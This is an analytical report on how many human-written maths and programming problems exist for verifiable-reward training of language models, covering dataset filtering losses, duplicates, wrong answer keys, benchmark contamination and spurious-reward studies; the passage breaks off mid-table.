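A problem in Lean needs no answer key, but somebody has to write the statement in formal language without changing its meaning. The largest body of such work is Mathlib, a shared library that contained more than 200,000 formalised theorems by 2025. Mathlib makes a poor problem set, because many of its theorems are small steps towards larger results and each has a published proof that is probably already in models' training data.

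People have translated far fewer competition problems into Lean by hand. Of two widely used test sets, miniF2F has 488 problems and PutnamBench has more than 600. The total number of human-written competition statements in Lean is probably in the low thousands. That explains why FMC collected its 6,980 olympiad problems in ordinary language, to be translated, and why AlphaProof was trained on machine-translated problems.

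The possible supply is much larger. If someone could reliably translate the 260,000 proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving into Lean, each would be checkable without inventing a numerical answer. The supply of checkable proof problems is therefore limited more by a shortage of correct translations than by a shortage of problems.

### New problems each year

The AIME adds 30 problems a year. Models are often tested on it alongside the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which has rounds in February and November. Moshkov and colleagues collected problems from both contests from 2024 and early 2025, leaving out proofs and questions that give partial credit for a good estimate. This left 256 problems, 60 from the AIME and 196 from HMMT. Of these, 160 were from calendar year 2024, less than a third of the 512 problems DAPO uses in one training step.

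Contests that ask for proofs add fewer problems each, but there are more such contests. *Hard2Verify* (2025) took 70 problems from nine sources in the 2024–25 season, including 12 from the Putnam, a US university contest, and 29 from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a pool of candidate problems that the organisers release a year later. For *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), Hasan, Jain and Samin chose 35 hard problems from twelve olympiads and selection tests held in 2026. They left out geometry and aimed to roughly match the size of an existing 30-problem benchmark, so more suitable problems may have been available.

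No one publishes a worldwide total. About 100 countries send teams to the IMO, and if each sets 30 new problems a year across its national rounds and selection tests, the total is roughly 3,000 a year. Many would be too easy for current models, and most of the hardest would require proofs.

Programming contests probably add about 2,000 problems a year. Codeforces has accumulated roughly 10,000 since 2010, or some 650 a year. The AtCoder Beginner Contest is weekly, so it can add at most about 400 a year. The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the most prestigious event, produced 167 problems in the 14 years to 2024, or about 12 a year, according to *A-ProS* (2026). As a check on the total, the HardTests collection contains 47,136 problems, which averages about 1,900 a year over the 25 years or so that programming contest sites have been popular.

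These numbers are small partly because good contest problems take a lot of work. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), authors around the world propose problems to Codeforces, a coordinator picks the strongest, and at least two testers try each one. A benchmark team that wanted only the best recent problems from Codeforces and similar contests had gathered 584 by April 2025.

Together, mathematics and programming contests add roughly 5,000 problems a year, or about 0.25% of the existing two million. Even if all of them were hard enough to be useful, they would amount to less than a third of the 17,000 problems in DAPO's training set. The forums grow faster. The NVIDIA team downloaded 620,000 discussions posted over about two decades, an average of around 30,000 a year. But people often use the forum to discuss existing contest problems, and nobody has measured how many of the posts contain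 new ones.

### What the public counts miss

Open mathematics collections are almost entirely in English, apart from Chinese exams that they include in translation. Albalak and colleagues screened more than 460,000 problems for language and found only 101 that were not in English. Yet many countries have long-running contests of their own. *MathNet* (2026) draws on archives that include the Soviet Union's national olympiad from 1961 to 1991, municipal and district competitions in Serbia, and a Slovenian olympiad for technical schools. At the estimated 3,000 problems a year, 25 years of national contests would produce 75,000 problems. Forum users have already translated and posted some of these, so a lab that collected them all would gain fewer than 75,000 new problems.

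School exams outside China could add far more problems. China's exams supplied 277,000, and no open collection of similar size exists for India, Russia or Brazil. But the added problems would mostly be easy for a current model, so they could double the number of mathematics exam problems without helping training much.

Books are probably the largest gap. Fan and colleagues used only books they found on the open web, and removed any whose records marked them as restricted. Their 1,578 mathematics books produced 560,000 questions. At that rate, every further thousand books would add about 355,000 before repeats are removed. But many exercises have no published solution. *DOoM* (2025), a benchmark of Russian mathematics and physics problems, uses school textbooks and olympiad archives because an earlier attempt to use Boris Demidovich's well-known book of analysis exercises failed for lack of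 verifiable solutions.

The private collections of AI labs are the hardest to estimate. Reflection AI started with over a million mathematics and science tasks from open collections, outside vendors and its own generators, but it doesn't give a figure for each source. For programming, it licensed problems from online coding platforms. A licence could give a lab the official tests that outside researchers can't download, which would make thousands of existing problems checkable. Larger labs can afford more of these deals, and they also commission new problems from experts.

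The full human-written supply may therefore be several million problems rather than two million. Most of the missing problems are probably easy or lack an answer key. The missing ones that are hard and checkable probably number in the tens or low hundreds of thousands, and come mainly from foreign olympiads, advanced textbooks and privately held tests. The table lists the main public counts, but its rows overlap, particularly those for the Art of Problem Solving and the programming collections.

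| Source | Date | Raw count | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams in NuminaMath | 2024 | 276,554 | School problems, many of them multiple-choice |
| Olympiad-type problems in NuminaMath | 2024 | 150,563 | Problems from competition websites, including proofs |
| AMC and AIME in NuminaMath | 2024 | 4,070 | US contest problems |
| HARP | 2024 | 4,780 | Short-answer problems from US national contests |
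| Omni-MATH | 2024 | 4,428 | Olympiad-level problems from 39 websites |
| OpenMathReasoning | 2025 | 540,000 | Forum problems after light cleaning; 190,000 have an answer from the thread |
| AoPS-Instruct | 2025 | 650,000 | Problems from the same forums |
| HardTests | To September 2024 | 47,136 | Programming problems from 13 sites; 26,600 have new tests |
| TextbookReasoning | 2025 | 945,683 | Questions with answers from 12,800 university books |
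| Science pool of Chen and colleagues | 2026 | 1,006,701 | Questions left after removing easy ones, partly model-written; 461,000 checkable by rule |
| Competition statements in Lean | 2025 | Low thousands (estimate) | Statements that people translated by hand |
| New mathematics contest problems | Each year | About 3,000 (estimate) | National and international contests, many requiring proofs |
| New programming contest problems | Each year | About 2,000 (estimate) | Problems from the main contest sites |

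## How duplicates, unusable formats and missing answers shrink the stock

Big-Math filtered out about three-quarters of the human-written problems it collected. Some were duplicates, some had no clear answer, and many came in a format that a program could not mark reliably. DeepMath-103K kept only about one raw question in thirty. The remaining problems in both sets include some that current models find too easy, so the usable stock is smaller still. However, some problems were lost because of the limits of early-2025 tools, and better tools could recover them.

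### Big-Math: from 643,374 problems to 251,122

Albalak and colleagues first cleaned each source separately. Within each part of NuminaMath, they removed near-copies using MinHash, which estimates how much two texts overlap by comparing short fingerprints of them. They also dropped every NuminaMath problem whose written solution did not contain exactly one boxed answer, because they took the answer key from the box. This rule would exclude a solution that boxed two roots separately or gave its answer in an ordinary sentence. This stage left 463,426 problems.

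The team then ran filters across the whole collection. For most question formats they combined simple text patterns, such as the letters A to D in order, with a language model that read each problem. The filters flagged:

- 117,018 multiple-choice questions
- 87,984 questions with several parts, because the team had no settled way to score a partly correct answer
- 40,509 proofs
- 27,952 semantic duplicates, which repeat another problem in different words or with different numbers
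- 6,324 yes-or-no and true-or-false questions.

These numbers cannot be added to get the total loss, because one problem can match several filters. Flagged problems were not always removed, either. The duplicate filter flagged 7,694 of the 12,000 problems in MATH, yet 9,257 stayed in, presumably because the team kept one copy from each group of duplicates.

After further checks, 204,112 problems remained. The team rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions as open ones and added 47,010 of them, for a published total of 251,122. That total includes 83,215 problems from Orca-Math, a set of school-level problems written by a language model. Without Orca-Math and the rewritten questions, 120,897 of the original 490,060 human-written problems remain, or 25%.

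| Source | Before filtering | Kept as written | Added back by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 276,554 | 63,609 | 35,211 |
| Olympiad websites | 150,563 | 33,485 | 9,019 |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 30,192 | 5,740 | 853 |
| MATH | 12,000 | 9,257 | 48 |
| GSM8K | 7,473 | 3,254 | 0 |
| HARP | 4,780 | 2,996 | 0 |
| Omni-MATH | 4,428 | 2,478 | 0 |
| AMC and AIME | 4,070 | 78 | 1,878 |
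| All human-written sources | 490,060 | 120,897 | 47,009 |
| Orca-Math (machine-written) | 153,314 | 83,215 | 1 |

Filtering removed at least as large a share of competition problems as of school exam problems. Excluding MATH, which other researchers had already cleaned, it left about 44,800 of the roughly 194,000 competition problems, or 23%. Many of those removed were proofs, including 30,357 in the olympiad set alone. Very little of the AMC and AIME set remained, partly because almost three-quarters of it was multiple-choice. Machine-written problems were kept at more than twice the rate of human-written ones, probably because a model had produced them in a uniform format with one short answer each.

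### Exact and semantic duplicates

Albalak and colleagues compared problems character by character, ignoring spaces, and removed only 4,229 duplicates, less than 1% of the collection. The MinHash pass had already removed many near-copies. An exact comparison also misses any pair that differs by one symbol. For example, "Find the sum of the first 20 odd numbers" and "Compute 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 39" would count as two different problems.

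Semantic deduplication compares meanings instead. A small language model turns each problem into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For two problems with embeddings a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Albalak and colleagues arrived at 27,952 by treating problems with a similarity above 0.5 as duplicates. They tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.95 and found that even the strictest could group unrelated problems together. They chose 0.5 because they could find no duplicates left at that level, and they accepted that some distinct problems would be removed too.

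The number of distinct problems lost this way could be large. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) tested similarity thresholds for the related task of finding training problems that match benchmark questions. Two reviewers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that, at a threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 sampled problems marked for removal were not copies of a benchmark question. The thresholds in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Xin used a different embedding model. Xin also counted a problem with changed numbers as distinct, whereas the Big-Math team wanted to remove such variants because they repeat a method that the model has already practised. Even so, 27,952 is better read as an upper limit on the semantic duplicates that remained at that stage than as a count of them.

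### A solvability filter that removes hard problems

Big-Math's last important filter was meant to catch wrong answer keys. Two models from 2024 tried each problem: Llama-3.1-8B made 64 attempts and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B made five to eight. The filter kept a problem if any attempt matched the key and discarded it otherwise, so it also removed problems with correct keys that were too hard for both models.

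Like the Motif 3 team's screening, this filter loses many good problems. If the larger model solved a problem 2% of the time and the smaller one 0.1% of the time, the filter would discard it about four times out of five, even if its listed answer was correct and the larger model had eight attempts. Albalak and colleagues acknowledged the weakness and suggested using a stronger model. They did not apply the filter to HARP, Omni-MATH, MATH or GSM8K, which came with answers already extracted. It might have removed much of HARP and Omni-MATH, because Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of either. The team did apply it to the olympiad and forum problems, the hardest of which are the ones a lab would most want today.

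### DeepMath-103K: from 2,869,000 questions to 95,000

He et al. drew their raw questions from NuminaMath and from the Math StackExchange parts of two other collections, MMIQC and WebInstructSub. About 385,000 of NuminaMath's 860,000 problems are machine-written, judging by the sizes of its human-written parts, and they make up at most about 13% of the raw pool. The roughly two million questions from MMIQC and WebInstructSub began as forum posts by people, but both collections used the same forum, so the pool probably contains many of them twice.

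The team filtered the pool in four steps:

1. For each question, they found the five most similar problems in 14 benchmarks, and a language model judged whether any of them was the same problem. If so, they discarded the question.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the difficulty of each remaining question six times on a scale from the Art of Problem Solving. The team kept questions with an average of 5 or more.
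3. GPT-4o discarded questions that had no single checkable answer and rewrote chatty forum posts as plain problems.
4. DeepSeek-R1 solved each problem three times. The team kept the problem only if all three answers agreed with one another and with the original answer, where there was one.

This left 95,000 problems, or 3.3% of the pool, and the team added 8,000 easier ones from another set. The work took $138,000 in GPT-4o fees and 127,000 hours on Nvidia H20 chips, or $1.45 and 1.3 chip-hours for each of the 95,000 problems. Assuming $2 per chip-hour, the total is about $4 per problem, even though people had already written the questions and posted them for free.

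The first step was sometimes too strict. It discarded a question about the number of routes across a 20 × 20 grid because the judge had matched it to an AIME problem about paths on an 8 × 8 grid that change direction exactly four times. The AIME problem has a different answer and needs an extra idea.

The fourth step produces more reliable answer keys than Big-Math's filter, which needed only one matching attempt, but it discards even more of the hard problems. If R1 solves a problem with probability p, all three attempts are correct with probability p³, so a problem that R1 solves 90% of the time passes 73% of the time. The pass rate falls to 12.5% for a problem that R1 solves half the time, and to under 1% for one that it solves 20% of the time. DeepMath-103K covers advanced mathematics, but it probably contains few problems that R1, a model from January 2025, usually got wrong.

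### Why the sizes of datasets cannot be added together

New collections appear often, and adding up their sizes makes the supply look much larger than it is. Xin combined sixteen open mathematics training sets after removing repeats within each one. The combined sets had 1,673,514 entries but only 1,197,691 different texts, so 28% of the entries were extra copies. The true share is higher, because this comparison counts a reworded problem as a new one. One of the sixteen sets also consists of machine-made questions from *Golden Goose*, which probably lower the measured share because few of them appear in the other sets.

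Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced where such problems came from. They gave each problem a fingerprint and went through the datasets in order of release to credit each problem to the place where it first appeared. They compared the remaining problems by embedding and checked the matches by hand. More than 99% of 1.45 million problems came from 20 original sources. Most of the training sets were new selections from the same few collections, especially NuminaMath.

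Their table of sources also gives an estimate of the machine-written share. Sources they class as synthetic account for about 455,000 problems, or 31%. Another 985,000 came from people, but this number is inflated. For instance, the table has 342,217 problems from Chinese school exams, about 66,000 more than NuminaMath originally had. Rewritten versions, such as a multiple-choice question turned into an open one, probably explain part of the difference.

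DeepMath-103K is the main exception to this pattern of reuse. The DeepMath-103K paper compared the set with five other open sets, treating two problems as the same if their similarity was above 0.98. By this measure, 82,810 of its problems, about 80%, appeared in none of the others. A reworded copy could easily score below 0.98, so the number of truly new problems is somewhat lower.

### Wrong answer keys

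Some problems that survive filtering have wrong or incomplete answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined problems from DeepScaleR, a widely used set of about 40,000, on which a 7-billion-parameter model's answer differed from the key. GPT-5 Pro classified 9% of these keys as incomplete, for example because the problem had several valid answers and the key listed only one. That is roughly 1,400 problems, or about 3% of the set. Any incomplete keys that matched the model's answers would add to this.

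Answer keys can be much worse outside mathematics. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which models turn questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Even when the key is right, a checker can reject a correct answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit of 226,000 answers marked wrong. About 38.5% of them were correct, and the checker had usually mishandled language, formatting or notation.

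Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If 50 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys, a model that solves 95% of the other 950 will fail about 48 of them and will also appear to fail the 50 with wrong keys. More than half of the problems that look unsolved are therefore faulty. A weaker model that solved only half of the 950 would leave 525 apparently unsolved, and fewer than one in ten of those would be faulty. A lab that keeps only the problems its best model appears to fail will therefore collect faulty problems along with hard ones.

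The effect of a wrong answer key on training depends on whether the model ever makes the same mistake. If it never does, the problem is wasted. If one attempt in eight matches the wrong key, training weights that attempt heavily as a rare success, which makes the mistake more likely and any correct attempts among the other seven less likely.

Zhu and Kang measured this by replacing correct answer keys with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 percentage points lower than with clean data when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Five modified training algorithms did not make up for the bad keys. In the database task, training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5–12% across five models.

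*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. When up to 30% of the keys were replaced with the model's most common wrong answer, results in most settings were close to those from clean data. This is roughly consistent with the small loss Zhu and Kang found at 10%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas keys that match the model's own mistakes gradually lower its accuracy.

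A modest number of wrong keys therefore seems tolerable in a large, mixed collection. Accepting a few percent of errors may be better than running a filter that also removes most of the hard problems. That reasoning is less safe for a small set of very hard problems, where half the keys could be wrong. There, it is probably worth paying an expert, or running a much stronger model, to check each key.

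### Which losses better tools can reverse

The losses from duplicates are permanent, because an exact copy adds no new problem and better software cannot change the fact that many datasets share the same sources. Most of the other losses can be at least partly reversed.

Rewriting multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones already works well. Big-Math used Llama-3.1-405B to remove the options and ask for the answer instead. "What is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?", for example, needs no options because the answer is a single number, 77. A question about which of two expressions is larger is harder to fix, because it still has only three possible answers. Of the roughly 117,000 multiple-choice questions, 88,983 passed the checks on the rewriting. Big-Math then dropped about 40,000 of these, either because neither of two Llama models could solve them or because the smaller one always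 could. A stronger model could recover some of the unsolved ones.

Models also seem to learn more from the rewritten questions. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on AMC and AIME problems with and without the multiple-choice format. Without it, the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks was 16.4 rather than 15.0, and its score on olympiad problems was 14.8 rather than 14.2. Both gains are small, and they come from a small model.

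Many of the 87,984 problems flagged as multi-part questions may not have needed removing. The language model flagged only about 30,500 of them, and text patterns such as "(1) … (2)" flagged most of the others. Albalak and colleagues found that the model caught over 98% of real multi-part questions in their samples. If that held for the whole collection, more than half of the flagged problems had only one answer, and the patterns had matched things like numbered conditions. A program could also split a real multi-part question into separate problems, or require every part to be correct.

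Proof problems are harder to recover. A lab can turn some into questions with a final answer, as the NVIDIA team did with its forum problems, but this tests the result rather than the argument. A language model can grade the proof, though these graders tend to be too generous. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model judge accepted a third of the wrong answers on a standard mathematics test, and judging a full proof is harder than judging a short answer. Lean avoids this leniency but depends on a correct translation into its formal language. One system translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct.

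Problems that were too hard for the Llama models are the easiest to recover, because a lab only has to run the filter again with a better model. Better checkers would recover others. *ReDiPPO* (2026) trained on only the 40,188 DeepMath-103K problems whose answers are integers, the simplest kind to check. A checker that reliably handled fractions and formulas would make the rest usable. Wrong answer keys may also become less of a problem, since *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) proposes a way to correct them during training.

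Big-Math kept about 168,000 of its 490,060 human-written problems, including rewritten questions. Its filters flagged another 110,000 as proofs or as having several parts. If better tools recovered half of those, and few of them had other faults, the total would rise to roughly 223,000, or 45% of the raw count. The same rough estimate for competition problems outside MATH gives about 88,000 of 194,000.

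## How contamination makes problems unusable

Contamination is overlap between a model's training data and the problems later used to test or reward it. Training collections often contain test problems, which a lab has to remove for the test to be valid, though this removed only about 2% of one large collection. A model may also have read a problem and its answer during pretraining, and can then earn the reward by remembering the answer. Memorised answers are harder to detect and have misled researchers about which training methods work, but models still seem to learn a good deal from public problems.

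### Test problems in the training pool

To build DeepMath-103K, He and colleagues used only the training portions of existing datasets and avoided any known test material. Even so, their raw pool of problems contained 90% of AIME 2024 and 90% of a test set from the 2023 AMC. It also contained 76.6% of MATH-500 (a widely used sample of 500 test problems from MATH), 35.7% of Minerva Math and 33.6% of OlympiadBench. People copy contest problems from site to site, so avoiding the official test files gives little protection.

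These percentages are shares of the tests, not of the whole pool of problems. For AIME 2024, 90% is 27 problems. The NVIDIA team removed only 1.8% of its forum problems for resembling popular benchmarks.

A forum post may ask a test question in different words, so He and colleagues had a language model judge the matches closest in meaning. As in the grid-path case described earlier, the judge also discarded questions that were merely similar. One forum question, which asked for the largest amount that coins of 3, 5 and 9 paise cannot pay exactly, was matched to an AMC problem with coins of 6, 10 and 15 cents. The 9-paise coin is redundant, because three 3-paise coins make the same amount, so the standard formula for two coins gives the answer, 3 × 5 − 3 − 5 = 7. That formula does not work for the AMC problem, where every pair of coins has a common factor. The largest amount those coins cannot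 pay is 29 cents, and the problem asks for the sum of the digits of that amount, which is 11.

He and colleagues present both pairs as successful catches. Such strictness is reasonable for protecting a test, since practice on the easy coin problem might help a little with the hard one. But it wastes training problems, though the total loss is small.

### Copies that filters miss

Filters can also be too lenient. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of the pretraining text and everything from the later training stages, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches to each problem in two programming benchmarks were duplicates. A training example counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the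 test problem. For example, one test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing.

By this definition, every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, and so did 76% of the Codeforces problems. The Codeforces number depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. The judge checked up to 500 pairs per problem, so even if no duplicates existed, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would flag at least one pair for more than three-quarters of the problems. In a check by hand, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, although a stronger model then re-examined the flagged pairs. A safer number is 28%, the share of Codeforces problems whose closest match was a duplicate. But the search covered only 1% of the pretraining text, and searching the rest would probably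 find more.

Most published filters look for shared strings of text, and they caught few of these duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together they removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Filters can miss even exact copies. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data included at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles, until its developers corrected the mistake.

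Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much such duplicates raise scores. They reworded half of the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning questions about short stories. The reworded problems made up 500 of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the duplicates. Deleting only the leaked problems from a test therefore does not repair it, because models trained on them also score higher on the rest.

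### Answers that the model already knows

A lab can search its own training collection for test problems, but establishing what a model memorized during pretraining is harder. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and letting it continue. The model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

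In one case, a related Qwen model was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and correctly answered 7. It first completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, which it could not have done through mathematical skill alone.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
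| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after the Qwen model's release, and its recall disappears on both. When given 80% of the text, the model exactly completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems, even though it cannot have memorised them. This is probably because many contest problems end in stock phrases.

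A memorised problem can harm training without anyone noticing. If the model recalls the answer in only some attempts, the training update strengthens that recall. The problem's pass rate also looks ideal, so a filter based on pass rates keeps it.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

Memorisation may explain one of the stranger results in this field. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, where it had started at 49.4%:

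- Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points.
- Rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points.
- Rewarding attempts at random, as if by coin flip, raised it by 21.4 points.
- Rewarding any answer inside a box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8 points.

Random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

Part of the effect came from a starting score that was too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper, reports criticism that the model's true starting score was about 64.3%. From that baseline, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format lowered the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent learning was adjustment to the format.

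To explain the 6.5-point gain from coin-flip rewards, Shao and colleagues propose that training amplified a useful habit. The model often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run it, and the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without it.

Random rewards could strengthen such a habit because training limits how far one update can change the probability of each word. In a typical set-up, the limit is 20% of the current probability. A word with a probability of 0.5 hits the limit at 0.6. A word with a probability of 0.85 would hit it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit doesn't stop words this likely from becoming likelier.

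Wu and colleagues accept that this mechanism exists but think that what it amplifies is mostly memorised answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers, so no model could have seen them before. They trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300. The answers were long decimals that the model rarely got exactly right, so they gave partial credit:

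reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the true answer is 50 and the model says 50.5, for example, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.005 = 0.745. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance.

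This is good evidence that correct rewards teach something new on unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence that memory explains the gains on MATH-500, because long arithmetic differs from contest mathematics in other ways besides being unfamiliar. The AIME results allow a closer comparison. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, which the Qwen model partly remembers. On AIME 2025, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year's test has only 30 problems, so the exact difference is uncertain.

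Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the Qwen model. After training with wrong rewards, the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but a lower probability to the full text. Llama and OLMo showed no such split. Yan and colleagues also traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests by adjusting neurons there. However, they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve in some other way.

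Together, these studies suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. Yan and colleagues saw the largest effects of such rewards on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, but in the truncation test the Qwen model could complete only 0.4% of the Minerva Math questions. Unless the model remembered the answers without the wording of the questions, something else must have raised its score.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also doubt, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, that contamination alone explains the gains from random rewards. They found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and no similar gain in a smaller Qwen model that may have been just as contaminated. They also reject the update limit as the cause, because it affected no more than 0.2% of words and the gains often appeared without it. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most attempts are already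 right. This explains why strong models suffer less, but it doesn't clearly explain why they improve. In addition, their main example outside the Qwen family was a version of Llama whose base and teacher models both showed contamination on MATH-500.

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi treat the cause as an open question and conclude that almost any reward can look useful when the test is older than the model. This affects estimates of a problem collection's worth, since researchers usually judge a collection by how much it raises scores on such tests. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

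### How publication spends a problem

A contest problem is a clean test only for models whose training data ends before the problem appears online. After that, people post solutions, web crawlers collect them, and later models may train on them. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models a few hours to a few days after each contest. It gathered 162 problems from seven contests this way in 2025.

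They also estimated how inflated models' scores are on older contests by comparing scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 edition than expected after this adjustment, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest that is probably in fewer training sets.

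Some problems are partly contaminated before the contest takes place because similar problems are already online. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 AIME problems of 2025 and found similar versions of eight, compared with one of the 30 from HMMT. These eight were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. But contest writers have reused the same ideas for decades, so a model trained on most of the older problems will have seen the ideas behind many of the new ones.

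An unsolved research problem stays uncontaminated for longer, because there is no solution to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a test of 68 mathematical conjectures that were all open in August 2026. By October 29, people or AI systems had settled 17 of them, a quarter of the test. All the solutions came after the latest known training cutoff of any model that Epoch AI had tested, so they had not contaminated the results. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the solved conjectures and compare scores on the remaining 51.

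Models don't memorize every published problem. The Qwen model could reproduce almost none of Minerva Math, which had been public for years. A problem's fame and how often it is repeated probably matter more than its age, since a model is more likely to memorize a problem that appears on hundreds of pages than one in a single file. If so, problems from the best-known contests are most at risk, and dataset builders collect those first.

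### What public problems can still teach

A lab could argue that contamination mainly affects the measurement of progress, because old problems that are useless as tests can still train a model to solve new ones. The results in DeepMath-103K (He et al.) support this. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the paper's collection of public problems raised its score by 23.0 points on AIME 2024 and 19.1 points on AIME 2025. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained 12.7 and 12.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to AIME 2025, which took place after the models' release.

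Learning the answer format explains some of that gain, but probably not most of it. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewards unrelated to correctness raised the same mathematics model's AIME 2025 score by at most 4.5 points. Subtracting this from the gain leaves around 15 points for what the model learned from the problems, though this is only a rough estimate because the two teams used different set-ups.

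Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion about the method in general. Several well-known gains shrank or disappeared when they compared models with equal numbers of attempts and stopped counting contaminated tests as evidence of reasoning. They still consider the training effective for checkable work. The Erdős conjectures provide stronger evidence that models can do more than recall. OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October 2026 settled many of these conjectures, which had no earlier proofs for a model to memorise.

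How much a model learns from a public problem may depend on whether it sees the original again or a new version. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of MBPP. Exact copies of the problems raised its score by 16.6 points on that half but only 2.4 on the other. Reworded versions raised it by 8.7 points on the trained half and 7.2 on the other, and improved its score on a separate programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%. On MuSR, however, exact copies helped both halves equally, so rewording is not always necessary for improvement on the other half.

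The reply is weaker where labs use test scores to decide how to train. A team that tested a Qwen model only on MATH-500 could have concluded that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones, and that answer keys are hardly worth paying for. Testing on AIME 2025 would have shown otherwise. Misleading scores can therefore lead a lab to buy the wrong problems or keep a poor training method.

A lab can avoid this by testing on a private set of new problems, and the set need not be large. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error of its score is about 9 points with 30 problems and 2.2 points with 500. A few hundred new problems for each generation of models would be enough for most comparisons, far fewer than the 17,000 that DAPO used for training.

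## How fast improving models outgrow the hardest problems

As a model improves, the stock of usable problems shrinks because problems it used to fail become too easy. The hardest sets with known answers now stay hard for about a year. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which mathematicians wrote from their own research, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026. Harder problems written by people are mainly ones that nobody has solved. They make good tests, but there are few of them, and a model that never solves them learns almost nothing from trying.

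### How a pool shrinks without losing a problem

This example uses an invented pool of 100,000 problems, divided into six groups by difficulty. A problem counts as useful while the model solves it in 2% to 70% of attempts, roughly the range that task builders aim for. In the example, each new model has ten times the previous model's odds of solving any given problem, where odds are the ratio of successes to failures. If one model has a 5% pass rate on a problem, its odds are 1 to 19. The next model's odds are 10 to 19, a pass rate of 34%.

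| Problems in group | Pass rate at first | After one improvement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 15,000 | 25% | 77% | 97% |
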